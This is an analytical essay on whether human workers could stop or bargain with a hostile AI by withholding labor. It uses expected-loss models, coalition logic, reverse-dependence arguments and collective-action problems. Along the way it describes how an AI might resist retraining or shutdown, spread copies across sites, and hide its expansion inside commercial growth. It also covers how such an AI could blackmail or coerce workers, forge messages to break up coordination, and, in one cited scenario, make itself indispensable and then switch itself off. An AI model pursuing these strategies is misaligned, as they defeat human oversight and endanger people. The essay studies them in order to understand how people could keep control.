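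In each of the first four rows of the table, the AI needs 60 technicians and would stop without them, but their leverage ranges from none to a great deal, depending on whether enough of them bargain together. The last row shows that they could also gain leverage without organizing if each became impossible to replace. Automation would reduce their leverage by lowering the number needed or by adding machines that can do the work.

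### Damaging an AI and directing it

The forty-one technicians in the example can stop the AI by walking out. If they stay out and nobody replaces them, they have shut it down, which is one form of control. But stopping an AI is different from getting it to do something. A blight can ruin a farmer without making him do anything in particular. To direct an AI with a threat, people have to make the harm depend on how the AI responds.

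Suppose people demand that an AI give something up and threaten a stoppage if it refuses. Let L be what the AI would lose in a stoppage, and c what it would lose by complying. Let p be the chance of a stoppage if the AI refuses, and q the chance of one if it complies. Refusing costs the AI pL on average, and complying costs c + qL. An AI that wants to keep its expected losses low will comply only if

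(p − q)L > c

Material dependence affects only L. The credibility of the threat determines p, and q depends on whether compliance ends the threat. If L is 100, c is 10, p is 50 percent and q is 10 percent, the left side comes to 40 and the AI complies. If q rises to 45 percent, the left side falls to 5 and the AI refuses, although it would lose as much in a stoppage as before. When p and q are equal, people have no leverage, however badly the AI needs them. For example, a storm is equally likely to cut the power whatever the AI does.

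A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the people who make it. Technicians lose their wages when they strike, and everyone who uses the AI loses its services. An AI that expects the technicians to give up after a week has little reason to make large concessions.

The promise to keep working if the AI complies may be even harder to believe. People who have discovered that an AI is hostile have a good reason to shut it down whatever it agrees to. If the AI expects this, it gains nothing by giving in and would do better to use the time to find replacements for human workers. The alarm that makes the threat to stop work most believable therefore also makes the promise least believable.

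Organization can help with both. A union can call a strike and offer to end it in return for a concession. If 41 frightened technicians quit separately, they stop the AI, but nobody can offer to bring them back. Wright makes a related argument about employers. In his model, they do best when workers are highly disorganized and are worse off when workers gain a moderate amount of power. Past some threshold, though, further increases in workers' power start to benefit employers, partly because strong organizations can bargain for cooperation and deliver it. Wright was writing about capitalists, who want profits, so his model is only weak evidence about what an AI with other goals would accept.

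People must also be able to tell whether the AI has complied. They could check whether it had given up a tenth of its chips, but it would be much harder to check whether it had stopped deceiving them or deleted every hidden copy of itself. If they can't tell, they can't make the stoppage depend on compliance, and q moves toward p.

When a threat is perfect, with p at 100 percent and q at zero, the AI will give up anything it values less than L but nothing it values more. It might hand over money or agree to expand more slowly. It might not let people retrain it with different goals, because a system that cares only about its present goals could regard this as no better than being switched off. Threatening to stop an AI is therefore least likely to work for the demands that matter most for control, such as retraining.

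People may not need the AI's consent, however. Technicians can threaten the company that runs the system, which wants revenue and may have no attachment to the model's goals. The company might lose far more from a long strike than from retraining the model. This works only while the company still has the access and skill to change the model, and while its managers do not rely on the AI's advice about whether to do so.

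## The first condition: people know what their work supports

The 41 technicians in the earlier example could stop an AI system partly because they knew that it ran in their building and would fail without them. Real workers would have to find this out. To have a reason to refuse, a worker must know that some AI is acting against human interests, that his work helps to sustain it, and that refusing would make a difference. If he doesn't know all three, he will probably keep working.

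### What a technician and a grid operator can see

A technician who replaces failed parts in a large data center gets work orders that list a rack number, a part and an error code. They don't include what the processors are computing. Knowing might not help her, because the same machines can serve a hospital, a class of students and a hostile AI within one minute. A misaligned model might also do useful work for paying customers nearly all the time.

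If she hears on the news that an AI has turned against its developers, she still has to find out whether it runs in her building. If it does, she may think, perhaps correctly, that refusing would achieve nothing, since the operator has spare machines and other technicians and might move the software to another site.

A grid operator balances supply and demand across a whole region, and a data center appears on his screen as one large customer. He can be fairly sure that disconnecting it would matter, because its backup generators have fuel for only hours or days. But he knows even less than the technician about what the data center uses its electricity for, and nearly everything else he keeps running is unrelated to AI.

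Other people hold the missing knowledge. A developer's safety researchers are the most likely to notice that a model is pursuing goals of its own. The data center's owner knows which customer rents which machines, and the engineers who plan for outages know what would happen if those machines went down. All of them can do their jobs without telling each other what they know.

### Disagreement about whether an AI is hostile

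Even specialists find it hard to judge whether an AI is a threat. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They write that people could lose control of an AI system, with little or no hope of regaining it, only if the system had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity.

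Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. Over the previous year, however, models had become better at undermining oversight, which made them harder to evaluate. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. They also noted that the length of the tasks AI agents could handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so any assessment like this goes out of date quickly.

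This assessment faced a serious test within months. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that AI agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, sometime between May and July. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that halting this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and chaired the February report, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

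Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected an established remedy, corporate liability. They and the panel differ partly in emphasis, since the panel also says that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. Still, informed people looking back at the same break-in disagreed about whether the AI's goals were the main problem.

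People could halt the agents without settling that dispute, because everyone could agree that a break-in was unacceptable. A technician at another company would have much less evidence, because she would see only hardware and would have to rely on experts who disagree. Whether she would stop work if everyone accepted the danger is a separate question.

### Being able to stop a system and knowing how

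Even if workers agree that an AI is hostile, and enough of them are ready to refuse, they may not know what to shut down. Logicians have studied this problem in general terms, as the difference between a group having a plan that would succeed and knowing which plan that is.

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, developed a system called coalition logic for analyzing social procedures such as voting. In coalition logic, the formula

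[C]φ

means that the group C has a joint strategy for bringing about a next state in which φ is true, whatever everyone else does. Take the data center that needs 60 of its 100 technicians, and let φ be "the AI has stopped". The formula is then true of every group of 41 or more technicians and false of every smaller group of technicians.

In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002), Pauly built the logic on games of perfect information. The players always know the current state of play, so a group that can stop the AI can also work out how. The formula describes only what the group has the power to do, so it would be just as true of 41 technicians who didn't know the AI was there.

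In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber standing in front of a safe whose code is 23087. He could open it by typing that number, and he knows that some code will work. But he doesn't know which one, and a wrong guess will lock him in the vault. They argue that a person is able to do something only if he has enough control and knowledge to identify a successful strategy and carry it out.

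The difference is in the order of two phrases. Let q be any situation the group cannot rule out, and s any plan it could carry out.

- The group knows that it has a successful plan: for every q, there is an s that succeeds in q.
- The group knows which plan succeeds: there is an s that succeeds in every q.

The robber meets only the weaker requirement, because for each possible code there is a plan that works, but no single plan works for every code.

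*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2017) points out that a group can also have a winning move without knowing that one exists. In one example, three people decide by majority vote, so any two of them can control the outcome. One pair can't tell which of two situations it is in, and the situations call for opposite votes. Another pair is equally unsure, but the same vote wins in both of its possible situations. The two pairs have equal power, but only the second knows how to use it. Workers can therefore be ignorant of a great deal about an AI and still know how to use their power over it, as long as the right action doesn't depend on what they don't know.

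### Two data centers

Imagine a hostile AI runs at one of two data centers, North and South, and the other site holds the records of a region's hospitals. Each site has ten technicians and stops if any five refuse to work. All twenty know this, but none knows which site the AI is using. They have one attempt to stop the AI, because if the wrong site closed, it would notice and have time to move.

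| Who refuses | If the AI is at North | If the AI is at South |
|---|---|---|
| Five technicians at North | The AI stops | The AI keeps running and hospitals lose their records |
| Five technicians at South | The AI keeps running and hospitals lose their records | The AI stops |
| Five technicians at each site | The AI stops and hospitals lose their records | The AI stops and hospitals lose their records |

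Whichever site the AI is at, five people could stop it without harming anyone else. The technicians know this but do not know which five. The only plan sure to stop the AI is to close both sites, which takes ten people and is certain to hurt the hospitals.

The problem grows with the number of sites. If the AI could be at any of 20 such data centers, people who knew its location would still need only five workers to stop it. Otherwise they would need 100, and 19 of the 20 closures would affect only harmless users.

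Threats are also weaker when people don't know which site the AI depends on. In the earlier bargaining example, the AI would lose 100 in a stoppage and 10 by complying, so it complies only if refusing would raise the chance of a stoppage by more than 10 percentage points. If technicians can close only one of 20 sites and must choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of closing the right one. The AI does better to refuse, even if it is certain that they will carry out the threat.

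In these logics, a plan counts only if it is sure to succeed. Many people would act on a tip that the AI was 90 percent likely to be at North, but in these logics that tip is no more useful than a coin toss.

The technicians might also learn the location by pooling what they know. If a purchasing clerk knows that the AI runs on the newest chips, and a driver knows that those chips went to North, they can work out together that the AI is at North. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this with a gang of robbers who can combine their information if they talk before the robbery. A gang that has to coordinate on the spot needs something closer to common knowledge, in which each member knows the plan, knows that the others know it, and so on.

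*Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses a stricter definition of what a group can do. The group's plan must work in every situation that at least one member considers possible. If four technicians at North were certain that the AI was there and a fifth still thought it might be at South, the five would not count as able to stop it. In practice, the fifth might trust the others.

If workers don't know what their work supports, the best remedy may be for them to trust someone who does. Jamroga and Ågotnes observe that a company's staff can carry out a plan worked out by an outside consulting firm. Similarly, a government agency with access to customer records could tell technicians which site to close. The technicians would not have to investigate themselves, but the agency would have to find the AI, and the technicians would need good reason to believe the agency.

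### Finding out in time

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis, examines how safeguards against an AI catastrophe might fail. When safety depends on people stepping in, they write, those people must be able to tell that something is wrong, have time to act, and have a practical way to halt or limit the AI's activity. Complexity, dependence on the AI's services, and the spread of its activity across many machines and organizations can each weaken all three conditions.

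They accept that switching off a model is often practical and effective when it runs on known machines, but they distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. If copies of a model run at several sites, closing one site may leave the other copies running, and it cannot undo what people and other software have already done with the model's output. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no measurements, so it gives good reasons to expect these problems but doesn't show how common they would be.

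The longer a group's refusal takes to stop an AI, the earlier that group has to know about the danger. A grid operator can cut off a data center within hours or days, even if it has backup generators. But spare machines could keep a cluster at full capacity for months after technicians stopped making repairs, and existing GPUs would last for years after chip engineers refused to work. Chip engineers would therefore need to recognize a hostile AI years before it became an emergency, perhaps before anyone had trained it. If they refused later, they could still slow its expansion, but most people in the supply chain would probably find out too late to stop a system that was already running.

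### Whether people would see an AI preparing to do without them

The optimists' best reply comes from Heninger, who argues in a post for AI Impacts that people would detect an AI running its own industry much more easily than an AI hiding its goals. A large data center campus takes years and thousands of construction workers to build. Neighbors and tax inspectors would notice a project of that size, and it would show up in satellite images. People should therefore get years of warning if an AI has to build an industry before it can safely dispense with them.

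But people can watch something being built without recognizing it as a threat. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investments. Developers have reasons to invest without a hostile AI prompting them, since their shareholders want much the same growth in chips, power and robots that such an AI might want.

Seeing construction would be weak evidence that a hostile AI was behind it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile AI is behind a company's plan for ten data centers and a robot factory. If an ordinary company would be just as likely to build them, seeing the building sites should leave the estimate at 1 percent. Even if a hostile AI were three times as likely to build them, the estimate should rise only to about 3 percent.

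People would be more likely to question some projects, such as a factory with no customers or a data center that kept receiving power after its owner had ordered it closed. Heavy spending to replace the last few specialists in a field could also be a sign. A company usually automates a job to save money, so it has little reason to spend that much, but an AI preparing to survive without people would have to replace every specialist. The spending could still have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of electricians or a government that wants its power grid to keep working through a war. It would also appear late, when the AI needed almost no one.

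One reader of Heninger's post complained that he had not tried to think through the AI's problems from its point of view, and so had missed obvious partial solutions. Commercial expansion may be one. An AI doesn't need to build a factory in secret if its owner already wants to build one, because the owner will apply for the permits and hire the workers.

Visibility helps people more in judging how much longer an AI will need them. They can count robots and chip factories, and check which power plants still need a human crew, without knowing anything about the AI's goals. They can therefore set limits in advance, such as requiring that people keep certain jobs on the grid. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some safeguards work without anyone first detecting a specific danger, and this kind of limit would be one. It would also apply to companies whose AI systems were harmless, and they would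 bear the cost every year, whether or not a danger ever appeared.

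## The second condition: people want to refuse

Someone may know that an AI is hostile and how to stop it, and still keep working for it. Refusing hurts them immediately, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and may be years away.

Imagine a technician who could stop an AI alone, so that she doesn't have to worry about whether anyone would join her. Let H be the harm she expects from the AI if it is hostile, w what she would lose by refusing, such as her job, and s what other people would lose if the AI's services stopped. She weighs all three by how much she cares about them. If t is the chance, in her view, that the AI is hostile, she has reason to refuse only if

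tH > w + s

If H is 100, w is 2 and s is 3, she should refuse once she thinks the AI is more than 5 percent likely to be hostile. If s is 38, that threshold rises to 40 percent. Someone who took the worst forecasts literally would set H so high that almost any suspicion would justify refusing, but few people reason that way about dangers they have never seen. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s, but people still work at coal plants.

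### Why an informed worker might stay

An AI that needs human labor could pay for it, promise rewards, persuade people or threaten them. Pay is the simplest, because the company that runs the AI already provides it. If some technicians quit, the company can offer the others more. In the earlier example of an AI that needs 60 of its 100 technicians, tripling the wages of those 60 would cost very little compared with the value of a large data center. An AI might also earn money by trading, or steal it, and hire people who don't mind breaking the law.

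People also keep working because they doubt that the AI is dangerous. A technician who had read everything experts wrote about the Hugging Face break-in might reasonably estimate a few percent chance that her own company's AI is dangerous, and the AI could give her arguments for a lower estimate.

She might also distrust whoever raised the alarm. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from the AI company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Air Force Times (2026), some military users were slow to stop using Claude, and others prepared to go back to it because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that the Pentagon's career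 IT staff thought the move was "stupid". Nobody had told these users that Claude was hostile, so they had much less reason to give it up than people in a real emergency would. Still, direct orders and an official security warning did not persuade some of them.

Other people might take the AI's side. In early 2023 a listener to the podcast Bankless asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how an AI could do anything in the physical world without someone to act for it. According to the *Transcript* of the session, he replied that many humans would be "lined up, cheerful to help you", and added with a laugh that "Bing", Microsoft's new chatbot, "already has its partisans". He thought an AI would get these helpers to build faster machinery and then do without them, because people are "glacially slow".

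A joke about a chatbot's fans is weak evidence of how many people would help an AI they knew to be hostile. If one person in a thousand would help, the world's 22.6 million electricity workers would include about 22,600 sympathizers, but a data center with 100 technicians would most likely have none. Sympathizers would therefore be more useful to an AI for one-off jobs, such as smuggling out a copy of its software, than for keeping it running day to day.

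Loyalty to other people is probably more common than loyalty to an AI. The biophysicist Stock observes in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026) that many talented people already neglect their families and friends to advance AI, and that countries compete to advance it. A worker may dislike an AI and still want her company to beat its competitors or her country to win a war. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in US operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A worker who cut the power to such a system during a war would weaken her own side. If the enemy had an AI too, she might decide that refusing would only change which AI won.

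Coercion could keep people at work when nothing else would. An AI can blackmail someone by email, but until it has robots it needs people to carry out physical threats. A government that benefits from the AI already has police who could carry them out, and many governments forbid strikes in essential services such as electricity. In Cotra and Lee's 2026 debate, Cotra said that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very salient".

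Forcing millions of people in many countries to work would be much harder. Workers under threat can also make deliberate mistakes that look like accidents. An AI might catch more of these than a human overseer, since it could watch every camera at once and compare each repair with thousands of others.

### Conspirators and ordinary employees

Lee doubts that an AI could win many people over. He wrote in Understanding AI that people trust longtime friends more than strangers, and that in-person conversations tend to be more persuasive than phone calls or emails. An AI would have no friends or family and could not meet anyone face to face. It might trick some gullible people into sending money or sharing secrets, but Lee thinks it would need people to help it for months or years and hide this from those closest to them.

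Some users now treat chatbots as friends or partners, so an AI might not be as friendless as Lee supposed in 2023. His argument is still a good one about conspirators, who take risks and have to lie to people they love. But a technician who replaces failed parts breaks no law and has nothing to hide from her family. She doesn't have to feel any loyalty to the AI or think about it much.

Personal ties may even make her less likely to refuse. If people trust those they know, as Lee says, a technician whose manager and coworkers all think the alarm is exaggerated will find it hard to walk out on them. The same ties would make her more likely to refuse if her family and neighbors came to see her job as helping an enemy. Lee's point about trust therefore gives no general reason to expect refusal, because the effect of trust depends on what the people around each worker believe.

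In the debate with Cotra, Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a whole society by directing people through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything people can. But his second reply was that he didn't think people would put up with it.

Lee offered this as an intuition, without evidence. Many people already take detailed instructions from software. Warehouse staff pick the items a computer lists, and Uber drivers go where the app sends them. But they do it for a wage and can stop when the shift ends. People whom an AI directed in everything would have far more reason to rebel, so Lee may well be right about the society he described.

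An AI could have a great deal of power without giving most people any orders. A power plant operator would get his usual schedule from his usual manager, who might have got it from an AI. Even if the operator found the idea of living under an AI's direction intolerable, he might never notice that anything at work had changed. If he did find out, he would be deciding whether to quit a familiar job, and that job would be much easier to put up with than taking an AI's orders through an earpiece.

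### Why an AI may become too costly to switch off

*Reverse dependence* is the dependence of people and institutions on an AI system, so refusal harms them. It raises s, the loss to other people if the AI stops, so even someone who fears the AI and would happily give up her own job might think it wrong to stop it.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this will happen by default. MIRI wants the world to stop developing ever more powerful AI, and it published the essay as its author's own view. The essay starts with the example of two competing investment firms whose AI systems are equally good and reliably outperform human traders. One firm has a team check every recommendation. The other follows its AI blindly, so it makes far more trades and much more money.

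People therefore hand over work to the best AI they can get and come to rely on the results. In 2016 Google used AI to cool its servers with 40 percent less energy. Once an organization has planned around a gain like that, giving it up feels like a loss. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be the most useful one available, so people would already have given it a large part in running the economy.

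The essay's main example is a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts an AI, and then saves 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a level that everyone recently accepted, but it would now mean letting 100 people die each week whom the hospital could have saved. With each stronger system, removal would mean more deaths. The essay therefore calls "We can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", meaning one that is physically possible but that nobody should count on.

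The problem may be worse than in this example. If the doctors who knew how to work without the AI had retired, the hospital might save only 60 people a week after removing it, fewer than it saved before it had any AI.

The essay also says that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost productivity and put lives at risk, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead.

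Hoover's own account supports the main point but not every detail. His *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931) confirms that people had suggested turning off the current at generating plants. By his account, he rejected the idea because he had made inquiries and learned that it would be "a great peril to life", since fire protection, water supply, sanitation, elevators and hospitals all needed power. Stopping them "even for an instant", he said, would kill someone somewhere in the country. He did not mention two minutes, a public outcry or lost productivity, so those parts of the story need another source.

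Edison had opened his first commercial power station in New York only 49 years earlier. In that time, Americans had come to depend on the power grid so much that they could not safely turn it off, even for a moment.

The episode is weaker evidence of what people would do in an emergency. Hoover was weighing lives against a gesture, which is an easy choice. The essay concedes that a threat to human survival would be a stronger motive, but argues that it would move people only if they agreed the threat was real. It adds that proposals that would kill people and cost billions of dollars tend to meet opposition. It cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which lasted 29 hours and may have killed as many as 90 people.

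Hoover asked people to put out their lights for one minute on the evening of October 21, and households across the country complied, according to American Heritage. Water pumps and hospital equipment kept running. People who feared an AI might similarly accept a shutdown that spared the most critical services, but only if someone had already arranged for those services to run separately.

People have also given up useful technologies because of their dangers. After several accidents, the United States and some other countries used less nuclear power than they otherwise would have. But power companies could burn coal and gas instead, so their customers still had electricity. Giving up AI would be harder if the only good substitute were another AI.

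### Replacing one AI with another

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives warned in November 2026 that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it.

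The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove than radios on a cell tower, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. One of their examples is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built its flagship model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the original model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

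Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairmen expect removing Chinese models to take several years and cost taxpayers billions if the models become established. A cybersecurity expert she quoted said that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. The chairmen want the government to support American alternatives, so they have some reason to emphasize how hard removal would be.

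The companies' own evidence is more mixed. IANS reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system would take six months, but it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. A company can therefore use a model heavily without being tied to it.

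The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is better evidence because it happened. Trump wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it", but he gave the military six months to stop using Claude. In March, users warned that replacing it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Claude had been the first AI model approved to run on classified networks. By September, the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

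Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 in October, citing the BBC, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude ran inside many of its systems. The removal took a little over seven months, far less time than users had warned it would. A determined institution can evidently remove an AI faster than its staff expect, which counts against the more fatalistic parts of the MIRI essay.

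However, the Pentagon was expanding its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI at the same time, so it stopped relying on one company's AI without relying less on AI overall. The MIRI essay anticipates this, noting that modern AI makes it easier to switch software because the AI can do much of the conversion work.

If one model turned out to be hostile but others were safe, people could replace it as the Pentagon replaced Claude, and reverse dependence would be a problem for months at most. Even so, seven months would be a long time to leave a hostile AI inside military systems. If developers had trained all the leading models in similar ways and each had the same fault, people would have nothing to switch to. A hospital would then have to go back to working without AI, and neither DoorDash nor the Pentagon has tried anything like that.

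### Who can hold out longer

When an AI and people need each other, each has power over the other, and the result of a strike depends largely on which side has to give in first.

Suppose each side must give in once its losses reach a certain limit. Dividing that limit by what it loses each day gives the number of days it can hold out. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Side | Most it can lose | Loss per day | Days it can hold out |
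|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| People without backup systems | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| People with backup systems | 60 | 1 | 60 |

Without backups, people would have to concede 20 days before the AI, even though they can absorb a larger total loss. If both sides knew these numbers, people would have no reason to begin the stoppage and the AI would have no reason to fear it. Backups that halved people's daily losses would reverse the result, and the AI would do better to concede at once. In Emerson's terms, backups give people an alternative source of what the AI supplies. People can therefore gain power over an AI by needing it less, even if it needs them as much as before.

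It is hard to say how much a stopped AI loses each day. Its software could sit unharmed on a disk for years, while some hospital patients could not wait an hour. A month's delay might not matter to an AI with distant goals. The greater threat would be what people did during that month, such as retraining it, deleting it or learning to live without it. The AI's owner would lose revenue every day and may give in much sooner.

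The kind of work that people withhold also matters. If technicians stopped making repairs, the public would lose nothing until the spare machines ran out. Cutting off the electricity would stop the AI much sooner, but everyone who relied on the AI would lose its services just as quickly. So the faster a refusal stopped an AI, the sooner the public would want the refusal to end.

Stock describes an extreme case in which an AI withholds its own work from people. The AI spends 100 years making itself indispensable to power, transport, food and even friendship, and then switches itself off. Within months, 95 percent of people are dead. The AI later restarts and hunts down the survivors. Stock does not expect this to happen, and the plan requires something to maintain the machines and turn them back on. In his story, robots already run the factories by then, so the AI no longer needs people. An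 AI that tried this today would need the surviving people to restart it.

A short outage would be much less risky for the AI. The AI might threaten to stop helping hospitals for a week unless people dropped a plan to retrain it. A hospital could resist that threat if it still had staff who could work without the AI, as the Ukrainian utility workers could without their computers. But keeping those skills costs money every year, and the MIRI essay's example of two investment firms suggests that competition will push organizations to stop maintaining them.

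## The third condition: people can refuse together

Technicians who know that an AI is hostile and want to stop it may still fail because too few of them act at once. In the data center that needs 60 of its 100 technicians, at least 41 have to refuse. If only 30 walked out, they could lose their jobs while the AI ran as before.

### The odds that 41 people refuse

Suppose first that the technicians decide separately. If each refuses with probability r, the chance that at least 41 of them do is

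P = Σ C(100, k) r^k (1 − r)^(100 − k), for k from 41 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k technicians out of 100. The last column of the table gives the chance that exactly 40 of one technician's 99 colleagues refuse, so that her own choice decides whether the AI stops.

| Chance that each technician refuses | Chance that at least 41 refuse | Chance that one technician's choice is decisive |
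|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 40 percent | 46 percent | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 97 percent | 1.3 percent |

If 100 people decide separately whether to refuse, they will almost never stop the AI when each is 30 percent likely to refuse, and almost always stop it when each is 50 percent likely. This is because the number who refuse is rarely far from the average.

But technicians' decisions are linked, because they follow the same news and talk to each other. Suppose the news is alarming half the time, and each technician is 50 percent likely to refuse then and 10 percent likely the rest of the time. Each technician's average chance of refusing is still 30 percent, but the chance of a stoppage rises from 1 percent to about 49 percent, because the AI stops almost every time the news is alarming.

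Correlation can also make a stoppage less likely. If the average is 50 percent, but the figure is 70 percent on alarming days and 30 percent on calm ones, the chance of a stoppage falls from 97 percent to about 51 percent. Shared information therefore raises the chance of a stoppage in a group that is usually too reluctant to act, but lowers it in one that is usually willing. It also gives whoever supplies it a great deal of influence. One convincing warning could lead most of the technicians to stop work, and one convincing reassurance from the data center's owner could keep most of them working.

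### Free riding and the assurance problem

A technician who wants the AI to stop may still have two reasons to keep working. One is *free riding*. If her colleagues stop the AI without her, she gets the benefit and keeps her wages.

The inequality from the previous section can include this. A technician who could stop the AI alone had reason to refuse if tH > w + s: her suspicion t times the harm H had to outweigh her own loss w plus other people's loss s. When she needs 40 others, her refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 40 of them refuse, but she loses her job whatever happens. If d is the chance that she is decisive, she has reason to refuse only if

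d(tH − s) > w

Suppose H is 100, w is 2 and s is 3. In the earlier case, she should refuse if she thinks there is more than a 5 percent chance that the AI is hostile. If each colleague is 40 percent likely to refuse, d is about 8 percent and that threshold rises to 28 percent. If each colleague is 30 or 50 percent likely to refuse, she should stay at work even if she is certain that the AI is hostile, because she would almost surely be giving up her job for nothing.

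Many people don't reason like this. Someone who thinks it wrong to help a hostile AI may quit even if quitting changes nothing, and strikers often despise colleagues who keep working. Unions also reduce w by paying members during a strike.

The other reason to stay is the *assurance problem*. Here a technician wants to take part in a successful refusal but doesn't want to be caught in a failed one. Say that taking part in a success is worth 1 to her, taking part in a failure costs her 3, and staying at work brings 0. If a is her confidence that enough others will refuse, she should join only if

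a − 3(1 − a) > 0

which means that a has to exceed 75 percent. If she thinks each colleague is 40 percent likely to refuse, she is only about 50 percent sure that at least 40 of the 99 will, so she stays. If she raises her estimate for each colleague to about 43 percent, her confidence reaches 75 percent. A small change in what she believes about the others is enough to change her decision.

A technician who needs assurance would walk out if she heard that everyone else already had, whereas a free rider would have one more reason to keep working. Organizers therefore need a different remedy for each problem. They can discourage free riding by offering strike pay or making it embarrassing to keep working. They can reassure people by collecting pledges that take effect only once 41 technicians have signed, so that nobody risks refusing in a group that is too small. Conditional pledges do less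 against free riding, because each technician would still prefer that 41 others sign.

### Why private messages may not be enough

Each technician who needs 75 percent confidence is trying to predict what her colleagues will do, while they are trying to predict what she will do. So they need something close to common knowledge that the AI is hostile, where each of them knows it and also knows that the others know it.

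The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) is a well-known demonstration of how hard it can be for people to act together. In a version with two technicians, Ana and Ben, the two can stop an AI only if both refuse. If the AI is hostile and both refuse, each gains 1. Anyone who refuses alone, or refuses when the AI is harmless, loses 3. The AI is probably harmless, and only Ana finds out whether it is. If it is hostile, her computer automatically emails Ben's, his sends back a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Ana and Ben each see only how many messages their own computer sent.

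If Ben hears nothing, the AI is most likely harmless, so he goes to work. If Ana's computer sends one message and gets no confirmation, either her message never reached Ben or his confirmation never reached her. The first is slightly more likely, because Ben's computer could send a confirmation only if her message had arrived. So the chance that Ben heard nothing, and will go to work, is just over 50 percent. Ana needs to be 75 percent sure that he will refuse before she refuses, so she goes to work too.

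If Ben's computer sends one confirmation and receives nothing more, Ben reasons the same way. Ana probably never got the confirmation, and in that case she will be at work. The same argument applies after two messages, or a hundred. By then both know that the AI is hostile, and each knows that the other knows, but neither refuses.

Rubinstein found this paradoxical, and real people would probably act after a few confirmations. Still, private messages have a real weakness, because whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. Michael Chwe, in *Rational Ritual* (2001), argues that public meetings and ceremonies avoid this problem because everyone present can see the others taking in the same information. With a show of hands in a union hall, 41 technicians could see within a minute who supports refusing and know that the others had seen it too, which Ana and Ben never achieve through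 messages.

In Rubinstein's game, messages disappear by chance. A hostile AI that ran the technicians' email could delete messages on purpose or forge messages from colleagues saying they had changed their minds, but a show of hands would be much harder to fake.

People can also hide their views from each other without any AI. Two electrical workers who criticized data center jobs in Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) used pseudonyms because their union's officers don't want members to attack the projects in public. Members of nine union locals complained to the magazine about working conditions and lost bargaining power. A worker with the same complaints might not know how many colleagues share them.

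### A strike threat at Samsung

Workers at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, overcame these obstacles in 2026. Workers at its rival SK Hynix had won bonuses worth a tenth of that company's annual operating profit, and the AI boom was making both companies rich. According to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026), the Samsung union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, more than half of the company's 130,000 employees in South Korea.

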